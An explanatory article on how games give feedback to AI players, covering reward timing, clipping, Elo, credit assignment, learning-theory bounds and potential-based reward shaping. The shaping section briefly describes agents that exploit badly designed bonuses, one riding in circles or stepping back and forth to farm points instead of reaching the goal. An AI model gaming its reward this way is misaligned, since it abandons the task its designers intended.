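# Feedback to AI players in games: when it arrives, how finely it grades play, and whether it depends on opponents

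## What kinds of feedback does a game give an AI player?

In the arcade game Space Invaders, the player earns points throughout the game. Each hit on the rows of descending aliens adds to the score, and aliens in the back rows are worth more than those in front, according to the Farama Foundation's *SpaceInvaders*, the manual page for a version that AI researchers use. But in Go, the East Asian board game, a player can place a hundred stones without earning anything, and the result arrives only when the game is over.

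Points and results are both feedback, which is information from a game about how well the player is doing. Researchers have written game-playing programs since the 1950s. Some search through possible moves and pick the best one they find. Others, called reinforcement-learning agents, start out playing badly and improve by trial and error. Language models, a more recent type, read a description of the game and write out a move. All of them have to work with the feedback that the game's rules provide, such as a score, a lap time, a finishing position or just a win or loss.

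### Timing, granularity and dependency

Two researchers in game AI, Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, sorted this variety with three questions:

- **Timing:** does the feedback come all through a round, or not until the round is over?
- **Granularity:** does the game grade how well the player has done, or record only a win or a loss?
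- **Dependency:** does the feedback rest on the player's own results alone (absolute), or also on those of competitors (relative)?

Single-player Space Invaders gives continuous, graded feedback that is absolute, meaning it doesn't depend on an opponent. Chess gives feedback only at the end of the game, as a win, draw or loss, and that result is relative to the opponent.

Volz and Naujoks wanted researchers to report these answers because programs had beaten chess champions and StarCraft professionals, yet a game developer with a limited budget could learn very little from those victories about which algorithm would suit a new game. The winning systems often combined several techniques with large datasets and expensive hardware, and there was usually only one such system per game, so there was nothing to compare it with. Each research competition also used its own software and rules. Volz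 and Naujoks proposed a standard report in three parts, covering the problem, the solution and its complexity, and how the researchers measured performance.

Volz and Naujoks treat feedback as part of the description of the problem. The same maze is a different task for a player who learns the penalty for each step immediately and for one who learns the total on arrival. They note that late and scarce feedback may call for more exploration, which means trying actions whose results the player does not yet know. They also note that when the game measures performance relative to other players, it often helps to react to those players' strengths and weaknesses.

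Atari games show how much exploration that can require. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first positive reward, according to *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), which presented the first program to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. An agent that has never scored has no evidence that one direction is better than another, but it has to keep trying. The point about rivals is easiest to see in poker, where a player who notices that an opponent folds too often can profit by bluffing more. A lone Space Invaders player has no opponent to study. Volz and Naujoks proposed both effects as reasonable expectations but did not test them experimentally.

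Before those guidelines appeared, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) had distinguished absolute from relative measures in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, which proposed testing general intelligence on a large sample of games. They defined an absolute measure for games with a single agent and a relative one for games with more. They thought the relative measure might describe an agent's abilities more richly but less objectively. They also liked scores for a practical reason. Many different events in a game earn points, so a score can separate a weak player from a very weak one when both might have win rates of zero.

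### How a program learns from feedback

In reinforcement learning, an agent in a *state* takes an *action* and receives from its environment a new state and a number, the *reward*. For board games, *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) defines the state as the position on the board, the action as a move, and the reward as the score of the final position, commonly +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The reward is also 0 for every position before the end.

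A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state, it may specify a single action or give each possible action a probability. During training the policy usually includes deliberate randomness, because an agent that always repeats its best action so far will never discover a better one. The agents in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the influential learning method DQN, began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to 10% over the first million frames of play.

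An *episode* is one complete play of a game. Many Atari games give the player several lives, so researchers can choose to end an episode when the player loses one life or only when the whole game ends. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) found that this choice can greatly affect an agent's results, and that popular software packages have different defaults for it.

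The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and it is what the agent tries to maximise. Most learning algorithms count later rewards for less, which is called *discounting*. If the rewards after successive actions are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 the timing of a reward makes no difference, and Plaat treats chess and Go this way. With γ = 0.99, a common setting for Atari, a reward 500 steps away keeps only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of its size, or about 0.7%.

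Discounting matters a great deal in the Atari game Skiing, where a good run takes roughly 500 steps and the penalty for missing a gate comes at the finish line. If γ is too low, a gate missed near the top of the slope barely affects the return, and an agent can improve its discounted return by going slowly, since a later penalty counts for less. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) therefore used a γ of about 0.9998, at which a reward 500 steps away keeps 90% of its size. Castro notes that the best policy for one value of γ need not be the best for another.

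A *value function* gives the return that an agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy from there. In a chess position with no draws and no discounting, a value of 0.5 would mean that the agent expects to win 75% of the time, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. Values matter because they link each state to the next one. If an action earns reward r and leads for certain to a new state s′, then

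V(s) = r + γV(s′)

so an agent that has learned the value of late positions can work backwards to earlier ones. It can also correct its estimate for one position from its estimate for the next, without waiting for the game to end.

*Credit assignment* is working out which actions caused a result. A chess player who loses after forty moves and receives only a −1 at the end cannot tell from that score which move was the blunder. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Games for Artificial Intelligence Research*, write that credit assignment is hard in video games partly because games are long, other players' behaviour is hidden, some actions work only in combination, and rewards are rare. It can be hard even in games that give plenty of points. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes the submarine game Seaquest, in which a player who rescues a diver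 gets the points only later, when the submarine runs out of oxygen and surfaces.

In a two-player game, the agent also needs an opponent. In *self-play*, it plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. An agent that plays an exact copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, however strong it has become, so researchers can't use the results of those games to measure its progress and need another method.

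### Three signals in one game

In self-play, as in other settings, three separate things are easy to confuse, partly because people call all of them "reward" or "score". *In-game feedback* comes from the rules of the game. The *training reward* is the number that the learning algorithm maximises. The *performance measure* is what an evaluator reports about the agent afterwards.

In Space Invaders, the in-game feedback, the training reward and the return can all differ. The in-game feedback is the points for each hit. Ordinary aliens are worth between 5 and 30 points, depending on how high up they start, according to the Farama Foundation's *Space Invaders*, the manual page for a two-player version. The DQN agents of 2013 learned from clipped rewards instead. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1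 during training. If an agent shoots a 5-point alien and, ten steps later, a 30-point one, its score rises by 35. The training return from those two hits, counted from the first with a discount factor γ of 0.99, is 1 + 0.99¹⁰, or about 1.9.

Researchers then report results on a different measure from the one the agent learns from. Castro says the usual practice on Atari is to add up an episode's rewards without a discount and convert the total to a *human-normalised score*. This is the difference between the agent's score and the score of random play, divided by the difference between a human tester's score and the score of random play. If random play earns 100 points and the human 1,100, an agent that averages 600 gets 50%. The practice continues in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), where the agents learn from clipped rewards but the reported results use the game's own score.

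Researchers clip rewards to a fixed range mostly because scores differ so much between games. Maximum Atari scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), and a learning algorithm with fixed settings works poorly across such a range. Clipping lets one set of settings work for many games. However, the agent can no longer distinguish a large reward from a small one, so it has no incentive to shoot a 30-point alien before one worth less.

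How much reward clipping matters depends on the game. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) argues that clipping tends to work well overall because the design of many Atari games suits collecting many rewards regardless of size. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) warns that clipping can produce qualitatively different behaviour. Clipping fails outright in Skiing because it shrinks the penalty for missed gates to a single point, whether the skier missed one gate or all of them, which leaves the agent no reason to steer through any.

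It can still be reasonable to use different numbers for training and evaluation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this and describes treating the reward as the only evaluation metric as a common mistake. Volz and Naujoks likewise hold that the performance measure should follow from the AI's purpose. They suggest that a suitable measure for a program that plays as a human's teammate might be how closely its behaviour resembles human play, which no score in the game records.

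### Elo ratings

For games between opponents, the best-known performance measure is the Elo rating, which came from chess. Each player has a number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and a player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is the player's own rating minus the opponent's. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1, as *Elo Uncovered* (2023) explains. After a game, each rating moves by a constant K times the difference between the actual and the expected score. *GTBench* (2024), a set of strategic games for testing language models, starts every player at 1500 and sets K to 20, so a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. Only the gaps carry meaning: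 adding 1,000 to everybody's rating would change no prediction. Evaluators therefore have to pin the scale somewhere, and *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of programs for the strategy game StarCraft II, pinned it by giving the game's built-in "very hard" opponent a rating of 1000. An Elo rating is thus relative through and through, whereas Volz and Naujoks advise absolute measures for benchmarks.

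### Eight games compared

The three questions give the following answers for the in-game feedback of eight games.

| Game | Timing | Granularity | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | End of the game | Win or loss, plus a margin in points if the players count the board | Relative |
| Chess | End of the game | Win, draw or loss | Relative |
| Space Invaders, one player | Throughout | Graded: points | Absolute |
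| Skiing (Atari) | Time throughout, gate penalties at the finish | Graded: seconds | Absolute |
| Poker, played for chips | End of each hand | Graded: chips won or lost | Relative |
| Riichi mahjong | End of each hand, final rank at the end of the game | Graded: points and rank | Relative |
| Racing game | Throughout | Graded: time and position | Time absolute, position relative |
| Text adventure with a score | At occasional milestones | Graded: points out of a maximum | Absolute |

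Skiing was the hardest of several difficult entries to classify because descriptions of its rewards conflict. Badia and colleagues describe a reward that arrives only at the end. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* describes a small negative reward at every step for elapsed time, with five seconds added at the finish for each missed gate. *Return-based Scaling* also describes negative rewards at each step. The more detailed account is probably right, since it fits the rule in the Farama Foundation's *Skiing* manual page that seconds are the only reward and penalties are extra seconds. So the player gets immediate feedback about speed but must wait until the finish for feedback about missed gates. A single label for the whole game would hide that delay, which is what makes the game hard.

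In poker, the timing of feedback depends on what counts as an episode. Feedback comes only at the end if an episode is one hand, but it is frequent if an episode is an evening of several hundred hands. A report of the timing is therefore incomplete without the length of the episode.

Hanabi, a card game in which all the players form one team, is a borderline case for dependency. Volz and Naujoks ask about competing players, and Hanabi has none, so by their wording the team's score is absolute. Yet an agent's result still depends on its partners, and the same agent may do well with one partner and badly with another.

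The three properties are independent of one another. For example, feedback in Go arrives late but is finely graded, because counting the final board gives a margin, such as three points or thirty. In a thousand throws of rock-paper-scissors, the player gets feedback after every throw, but only as a win, a loss or a tie.

An experimenter can also change one property and leave the others alone. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) altered Tennis, Breakout and Pac-Man so that the agent received its score only at the end of the game. This changed only the timing of the feedback, because the final score was as finely graded as before and, without discounting, the agent still had the same total to maximise. Dependence on opponents can also change on its own. In two-player Space Invaders, points still come throughout the game and vary in size, but a player also gets a 200-point bonus when the aliens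 hit the other player. This makes sabotage a possible strategy, according to the Farama Foundation manual page.

In practice, these properties tend to occur together. Feedback in classic board games is mostly late, coarse and relative, while feedback in single-player arcade games is mostly frequent, graded and absolute. If an algorithm does well on Space Invaders and poorly at chess, the cause may therefore be the delay, the coarse result, the opponent or something unrelated to feedback, and comparing the two games cannot show which. The altered Atari games can isolate the effect of delay because everything else about them stays the same.

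## What does an agent lose when feedback comes only at the end?

When the whole score comes at the end of the game, as in the altered versions of Tennis, Breakout and Pac-Man, an agent usually needs many more games to find the best way to play, even if that way hasn't changed.

Feedback that comes only at the end slows an agent's learning in two ways. It makes credit assignment harder, because the agent gets a single number for everything it did and must work out which actions mattered. It also makes exploration harder, because an agent that never reaches a reward has nothing to learn from.

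Playing more games helps an agent learn from final results only if those results vary. When an agent plays 10,000 games of Go against itself, each game has a winner, and good moves lead to wins more often than bad ones. With enough games, the agent can tell them apart. An agent that plays 10,000 games of Montezuma's Revenge without scoring gets zero every time, so more scoreless games won't help it learn which moves are better.

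### Judging one move by results alone

Suppose that a position in a game without draws offers two moves. After move A the agent goes on to win 50% of its games, and after move B 51%. The agent doesn't know these figures. It sees only wins and losses, so it plays n games with each move and compares the two win rates. Luck can make either move look better. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and to have an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, the agent needs

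n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two chances of winning. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The terms in square brackets measure how much single results vary. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.51,

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2499) / 0.0001 ≈ 39,000

games for each move, or about 78,000 in all. If the game instead paid a reward on the spot, equal to the chance of winning that each move leaves, the agent would see 0.50 and 0.51 after a single try of each.

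Because the formula squares the gap between the moves, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many games. For large gaps, about 380 games per move are enough if the better move wins 60% of the time, and 36 if it wins 80%. So an agent that learns from results alone can learn quite soon not to give away its queen, but it takes far longer to find the small improvements that separate strong players from very strong ones.

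Real programs adjust their play at many positions after each game instead of running a separate trial for every move, and a neural network applies what it learned in one position to others that resemble it. This sharing is a large part of why they can learn at all in games where almost no position comes up twice. The figure of 39,000 is for a learner without it.

Exploration can take much longer when feedback comes only at the end. Suppose a corridor has 20 junctions, each with one door that leads onward and one that ends the game. A player who chooses at random gets through about once in 2²⁰ games, or roughly once in a million. If the only reward is at the far end, an agent that starts at random will probably play hundreds of thousands of games before it gets any reward. If each correct door earns a point, the agent can learn the doors one by one in a few dozen games.

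### Two ways to estimate a value

There are two standard ways to estimate the value of a position. A *Monte Carlo* estimate is simply an average. The agent plays to the end many times and averages the returns that followed a given position or move. *Temporal-difference learning* instead updates after each move, shifting the estimate for the old position a little towards the reward plus the estimate for the new one:

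new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + estimate for next position − old estimate)

Here α (alpha) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the shift. The formula leaves out discounting. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) analysed how delay affects each method and also proposed a way to move late rewards earlier.

Temporal-difference learning suffers from *bias*, meaning that its estimates stay too close to their starting values. Suppose all estimates start at 0, a win earns a reward of 1 at the end, and the learning rate α is 0.1. The first win raises the estimate for the last position to 0.1. The position before it stays at 0, because the last position's estimate was still 0 when the agent updated it. In the second game, that earlier position moves a tenth of the way towards 0.1, which gives 0.01. One step further back, the first correction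 comes a game later and is 0.001. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that, in general, the first correction i steps before the end is only αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward, which in this example is one hundred-billionth at ten steps.

A common remedy, the *eligibility trace*, carries a reward back over many steps within the same game, but it weakens the correction by a constant factor at each step. The paper's main experiments use a factor of 0.9, so a position 50 steps before the reward gets about 0.5% of the correction.

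From this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs grows exponentially with the delay. That goes further than the theorem, which covers only the first correction. Later corrections are much larger because the estimates for later positions have risen by then. If the agent in the example passed through the same positions in every game and always won, the estimate ten steps before the end would reach half its proper value after a little over 100 games, and the estimate twenty steps before the end after a little over 200. In this case, the number of games needed grows linearly with the delay. The general case is harder because an agent that explores, or plays in a random environment, takes a different path each time and seldom returns to the positions it has just updated.

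Monte Carlo estimates have no such bias, because the final result reaches every position in the game at once, but they are noisy. Everything random that happens between a move and the end of the game affects the estimate for that move. One of the test problems in the *RUDDER* paper isolates this noise. The agent's first action decides whether it gets a bonus, and after that it drifts at random until the episode ends. The drifting changes the final reward by amounts that cancel out on average but can outweigh the bonus in any single episode, so the agent has to play enough episodes for them to average out.

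Arjona-Medina and colleagues also worked out how far such noise spreads. A random event late in the game makes the estimates noisier for every earlier position that could have led to it. If each position has three possible predecessors, one event affects 3 positions one step earlier, 9 two steps earlier and 27 three steps earlier. The number grows exponentially at short delays, but at longer delays the paths begin to overlap. Once the noise has reached every position that can occur at a given step, each further step of delay adds only a constant number of positions. Playing more games reduces the noise, but halving the typical error takes four times as many games.

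The paper also measured learning times. The table gives the average number of episodes, over 100 trials, that each method needed to solve one of the artificial tasks.

| Delay in steps | Temporal-difference learning, with eligibility traces | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66,000 | 11,000 |
| 20 | 172,000 | 23,000 |
| 30 | 306,000 | 42,000 |
| 40 | 467,000 | 57,000 |

When the delay became four times as long, temporal-difference learning took about seven times as many episodes and Monte Carlo about five times. These increases are large but not exponential. On another task, where the agent had to defuse a time bomb but got small immediate rewards for running away, Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that temporal-difference learning fell exponentially further behind their own method as the delay grew. The harm from delay therefore depends a good deal on the task, including whether the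 game offers smaller, earlier rewards for the wrong action.

### When is one verdict per game enough?

These results concern particular methods, but several groups have also proved theorems about whether any method could learn efficiently from a single piece of feedback at the end. The answers depend heavily on how that feedback relates to the individual steps.

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) studies an extreme case in which the learner finds out only whether each episode succeeded or failed. The paper proves that learning is possible. Over N episodes, the learner's *regret*, the expected number of successes it misses compared with the best policy, grows roughly in proportion to √N. With 100 times as many episodes, total regret is about 10 times as large, so the average regret per episode falls to about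 a tenth.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions. It also assumes that known features with fixed but unknown weights describe each episode, and that a logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, converts the weighted sum of those features into the chance of success. The learner must know an upper bound on the size of the weights.

A shopper who sees many full baskets, and is told only whether each bill was high or low, can eventually estimate the price of every item, because prices add up. The learner can work out the weights from enough successes and failures in the same way. But the guarantee gets worse as the number of states grows, and it can get exponentially worse as the limit on the weights rises. Chess meets the requirement of finitely many states, but it has far too many positions for the guarantee to be useful in practice. Finding the best policy at each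 round may also take too much computation. Chatterji and colleagues give a version that takes less computation, but it needs extra assumptions and learns somewhat more slowly.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for very large or even infinite numbers of states. Their learner receives the total reward at the end of each episode of H steps. To come within ε (epsilon) of the best possible result, it needs a number of episodes in the order of

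C × H³ / ε²

multiplied by a term for the complexity of the functions it uses as estimates. This is within a factor of about H of what a comparable algorithm needs when it sees the reward for every step, so Chen and colleagues call the two kinds of feedback almost equivalent in this setting.

The setting has three conditions. First, coverability, C, must not be too large. It is small when one fixed mixture of situations adequately represents what any of the learner's possible policies would encounter. Second, the functions the learner can choose from must include good approximations of the true values and rewards. Third, if the learner takes any of these functions and works out what it implies one step earlier, the learner must also be able to represent the result.

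Chen and colleagues show that even then, an agent can fail permanently if it first estimates how much each step contributed to the total and then explores based on those estimates. A wrong estimate can keep the agent in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm therefore fits the rewards and the values together.

They also found a two-step task in which the near-equivalence breaks down completely. The learner knows the rules, and the unknown rewards follow a fairly simple formula with d parameters. With a reward for each step, existing algorithms need around d²/ε² episodes. With only the total, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d. The task becomes as hard as a known search problem in which the reward is zero until the agent's choice comes close to one unknown direction, and the number of directions to try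 grows very quickly with d. Even when the delay is short, then, merging two rewards into one number can hide information the learner needs.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied offline learning, where the agent gets a fixed archive of recorded games and can't play new ones. Each record shows all the moves but only one score, which on average equals the sum of the rewards for the H steps. They proved that a learner may need about H⁴/ε² records for an error of ε, and that their algorithm needs only about that many, apart from logarithmic factors. When the records include the reward for every step, the known minimum is about H³/ε². Having only a single score can therefore multiply the number of records needed by about H or, with the same archive, the error by about √H. For a game of 100 steps, this means about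 100 times as many records or 10 times the error.

Their upper limit assumes that the archive covers the best policy's moves reasonably well and that the learner's functions meet conditions similar to those of Chen and colleagues. The example that proves the lower limit has one state per step, two actions and no randomness in where an action leads. The learner doesn't need to explore or learn where actions lead, so all the difficulty comes from recording only the sum of the H rewards.

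The score so far has been a sum, but Ren and Xie also consider an all-or-nothing objective, where the episode counts as a success only if every step succeeds. They prove that a learner may then need on the order of 2ᴴ records, even when the archive covers every individual action well. By their formula, getting within one eighth of the best success rate takes at least 2ᴴ⁻² records, which is about 260,000 for 20 steps and 275 billion for 40.

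In the corridor with 20 junctions, an archive of random play contains thousands of examples of the right door at each junction. Nearly all of those games still end in failure because of a wrong door somewhere else, so the records look the same whether a particular choice was right or wrong. A summed score rises a little with each correct step, but an all-or-nothing result doesn't change until every step is right.

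Most contests between players are easier to learn from than the worst case. A Go player can make several mistakes and still win because the opponent also makes mistakes, so each good move raises the chance of winning at least slightly. A puzzle that allows no errors is much closer to the worst case.

### Frogs and Skiing

Experiments with video games show both problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, Rodriguez Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018) trained three standard learning algorithms on eight games from GVGAI, a collection of small, easily modified arcade games. The algorithms were DQN, an improved version of DQN, and A2C, which in this experiment ran twelve copies of the game in parallel. Each algorithm trained for one million frames per game.

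One of the eight games was Frogs, a version of Frogger in which the player has to cross a dangerous road. It gives one point for reaching the goal and none along the way. All three learners scored zero, and none appears to have found a winning route during training. Two planning programs won every time. They had not trained on the game, but they could try out sequences of moves in a simulator before choosing one. Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues write that these programs only had to look far enough ahead to win. One of them, Iterative Width, looks for situations in which something about the game has changed, which guides its search even when there are no points to earn.

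Learning algorithms can succeed with only win-or-lose feedback. Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues say that DQN and A2C perform badly on games of this type, but all three learners in their experiment solved Wait For Breakfast, which also gives just one point for winning. The player has to sit down at the right table and stay there until a waiter has served the food. The room hardly changes, so an agent that moves around at random for long enough will eventually sit in the right place, and after that it only has to repeat what it did. The failure on Frogs was one of exploration, because an untrained agent is less likely to win that game by accident.

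The agents also trained for only a million frames, which is how long the DQN agents of 2013 took just to reduce their random moves to 10%. Those algorithms could not succeed at Frogs with that much training, but longer training or a better method of exploration might have changed the result.

Superman, another of the eight, falls in between. The player can earn points for catching villains, but only once they are in jail. The learners sometimes found a good sequence by chance but then failed to repeat it, because so much else in the game moves at random. Their best score was 800, compared with almost 6,700 for the best planner.

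The Atari game Skiing, which adds five seconds at the finish for each missed gate, has the opposite difficulty from Frogs. A beginner doesn't need luck to get feedback, since every run ends with a time and a penalty. Missing one fewer gate cuts the penalty by five seconds, so improvement shows up in the result from the start. But the agent gets no sign of which gates it missed or which turns, perhaps hundreds of steps earlier, caused the misses. Even with a discount factor very close to 1, it has to compare many runs to work out the causes.

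Agents can overcome this, as Agent57 did when it beat the human benchmark on Skiing. This fits the theory that learning from a sum that arrives late takes a lot of training but is possible.

### One bit per game

Another way to measure the loss is to ask how much information a result contains. The unit is the *bit*, the amount that a fair coin toss reveals. If an agent wins with probability p, then learning whether it won provides on average

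−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is exactly 1 when p is 0.5. It falls to 0.47 when the agent wins 90% of the time and to 0.08 when it wins 99%. If the agent wins one game in a thousand, each result is worth about 0.01 bits. An agent that always loses, like the learners in Frogs, gets nothing. (Chess, with its draws, can provide up to 1.58 bits, if all three results are equally likely.)

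The philosopher Toby Ord applied this limit to language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). These models first learn by predicting the next word or part of a word in a text, and Ord estimates that each prediction gives them about 3 bits to learn from during most of this training. In later training by reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 words or parts of words, or a million for long tasks, before it receives feedback on whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit. Ord concludes that the amount a model can learn from a given amount of computation falls by a factor of between a thousand and a million.

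The same division works for board games. A game of Go lasts around 200 moves, so its result, which carries at most one bit, provides at most 0.005 bits per move. Even that overstates what the agent learns about each move, because most of the bit has nothing to do with any particular decision. If the agent in the earlier example thinks it equally likely that a certain move wins 50% or 51% of the time, one game gives it almost a full bit about who won, but only about 0.00007 bits about which figure is correct.

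Ord cautions that a learner may fall well short of this limit in either kind of training. He adds that bits differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the text on the internet is of little use to anyone. A graded score could carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He also points out that programs trained by reinforcement learning quickly became far better than humans at Go and at Atari games. He explains that this kind of training can produce great depth in a narrow skill, but that the shortage of information leads to a lack of breadth. DeepMind's Atari agents, for instance, usually got worse at learning one game after training on another.

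Self-play helps explain the success in Go. Dwarkesh Patel notes on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that an agent wins about half its games against an opponent almost as good as itself, and that each result provides the most information at that win rate. A beginner that played only against a champion would lose every time and learn next to nothing. Throughout training, self-play keeps the information from each result close to one bit, the most a win or loss can provide.

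Search can, in a sense, make up for feedback that comes only at the end. Patel limits his version of the argument to *model-free* learning, in which the agent has no way to work out where its actions would lead. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a human world champion at Go, can do this because it knows the rules. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which follows many possible continuations, spends more effort on those that look promising, and counts how often it tried each move. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, says in the interview *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026) that the program's decisions come from a very deep search.

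These counts are also used to train the network. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a set of study cards on the interview, every move of a self-play game is labeled with the final distribution of visits in the search, which the network learns to predict, and with who won the game. The network's predictions then guide the next searches, which start from better candidates and so produce better labels.

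The winner's label is the same for every position in the game, so 200 copies of it still contain at most one bit. The search produces a different label at each move. Singling out one point on an empty 361-point Go board takes about 8.5 bits, so the search labels from a 200-move game could in principle provide as many as 1,700 bits. The real gain is much smaller, because the search mostly confirms what the network already predicted, and the network learns only where the two disagree. Even so, the agent gets a separate correction for each move, and it can learn from a good move in a game it lost.

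This doesn't contradict Ord's calculation, which is about learners that get only the final result. The additional information comes from the rules of the game and the computation in each search, much as the planners in Frogs got theirs from a simulator. The program still needs final results, because when a search stops before the end of the game, it has to estimate who is winning, and it learned to do that from the results of earlier games. If its estimates are poor, the search will direct the network towards poor moves.

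## How can late feedback be made to arrive earlier without changing the goal?

AlphaGo's search corrects the program at every move, but only because the program knows the rules and can try moves out in advance. An agent that can't do this needs another source of early feedback. One option is to keep the game the same and change the training reward, so that a good move earns a reward soon after the agent makes it. The agent may then learn to collect the new rewards at the expense of the game's original goal.

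### Bonuses that cancel out

Programmers often add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), show how this can go wrong with the example of a bicycle on a short track. The track has four squares in a row, with the goal just past the last one. Each step earns −1 point, except the step into the goal, which earns 100. A straight ride from the first square therefore earns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97.

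If the programmer now adds 3 points for each of the three forward steps before the last square, the straight ride earns 106. But a step forward followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the rider can repeat that pair forever. After 200 repetitions it has earned more than the goal is worth. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into a very similar problem in 1998, when they rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point.

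The fix is to subtract the same bonus for a step back that a step forward adds. The designer gives each square a number called its *potential*, here 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four squares and 9 for the goal. Each step then adds the change in potential to the ordinary reward. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4, so the pair loses 2 points, just as it did without the bonus. The straight ride again earns 106, which is 9 more than the original 97. Every other route from the first square to the goal also earns exactly 9 more than it originally did, so the best route stays the same.

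Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent uses for its ordinary rewards. Over an episode of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

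because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent has no influence over where it starts, so the bonuses shift the return of every policy by the same amount.

It is easy to overlook the condition that the potential must return to 0 when the game ends. A chess programmer might use the material balance as the potential, so that capturing a rook adds 5 points to the reward. The return to 0 subtracts those points. Without that subtraction, an agent would prefer winning with an extra rook to winning by sacrifice, although both wins count the same under the rules of chess.

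Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, may make a bad policy look best unless the programmer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this by identifying all the changes that preserve a given task's best policies. The online chapter *Reward Shaping* traces the basic idea to work by Porteus in 1975, before its use in reinforcement learning, and credits Devlin and Kudenko with extending it in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

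### A head start, good or bad

The bonuses help, even though they never change the total, because they give the agent information about its moves earlier. In the corridor with 20 junctions, where one door at each junction leads on and the other ends the game, suppose the potential is the number of correct doors so far. At the eighth junction, the right door gives an immediate bonus of 1 and the wrong door gives a penalty of 7. The rewards in a failed game still add up to zero, but a temporal-difference learner, which updates after every move, can tell the two doors apart as soon as it has tried both.

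Potential-based shaping does not help a pure Monte Carlo learner, because the learner averages whole returns, and from the eighth junction onward the bonuses add up to −7 whichever door it picks. Shaping speeds up learners that build on their own estimates for later positions, but it does not reduce the noise in final results.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that keep a table of estimated returns for every action in every state. One receives the bonuses, while the other gets none but starts with estimates that are higher by the potential of each state. Given the same experiences, both make identical corrections, and with almost all the usual rules for choosing actions they also behave identically. The bonuses therefore do little more than supply the potential as a first guess at each state's value, which the agent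 goes on to correct.

A potential acts as the agent's first guess, and a bad one can delay the agent in finding the best policy, though it can't change which policy is best. Wiewiora points to earlier results for tasks in which an agent must reach a goal as fast as possible. If the agent's initial estimates are too low, it may need a time that grows exponentially with the size of the task to find the goal even once. If they are too high and the task has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because the actions the agent tries turn out worse than estimated and it moves on to ones it hasn't tried.

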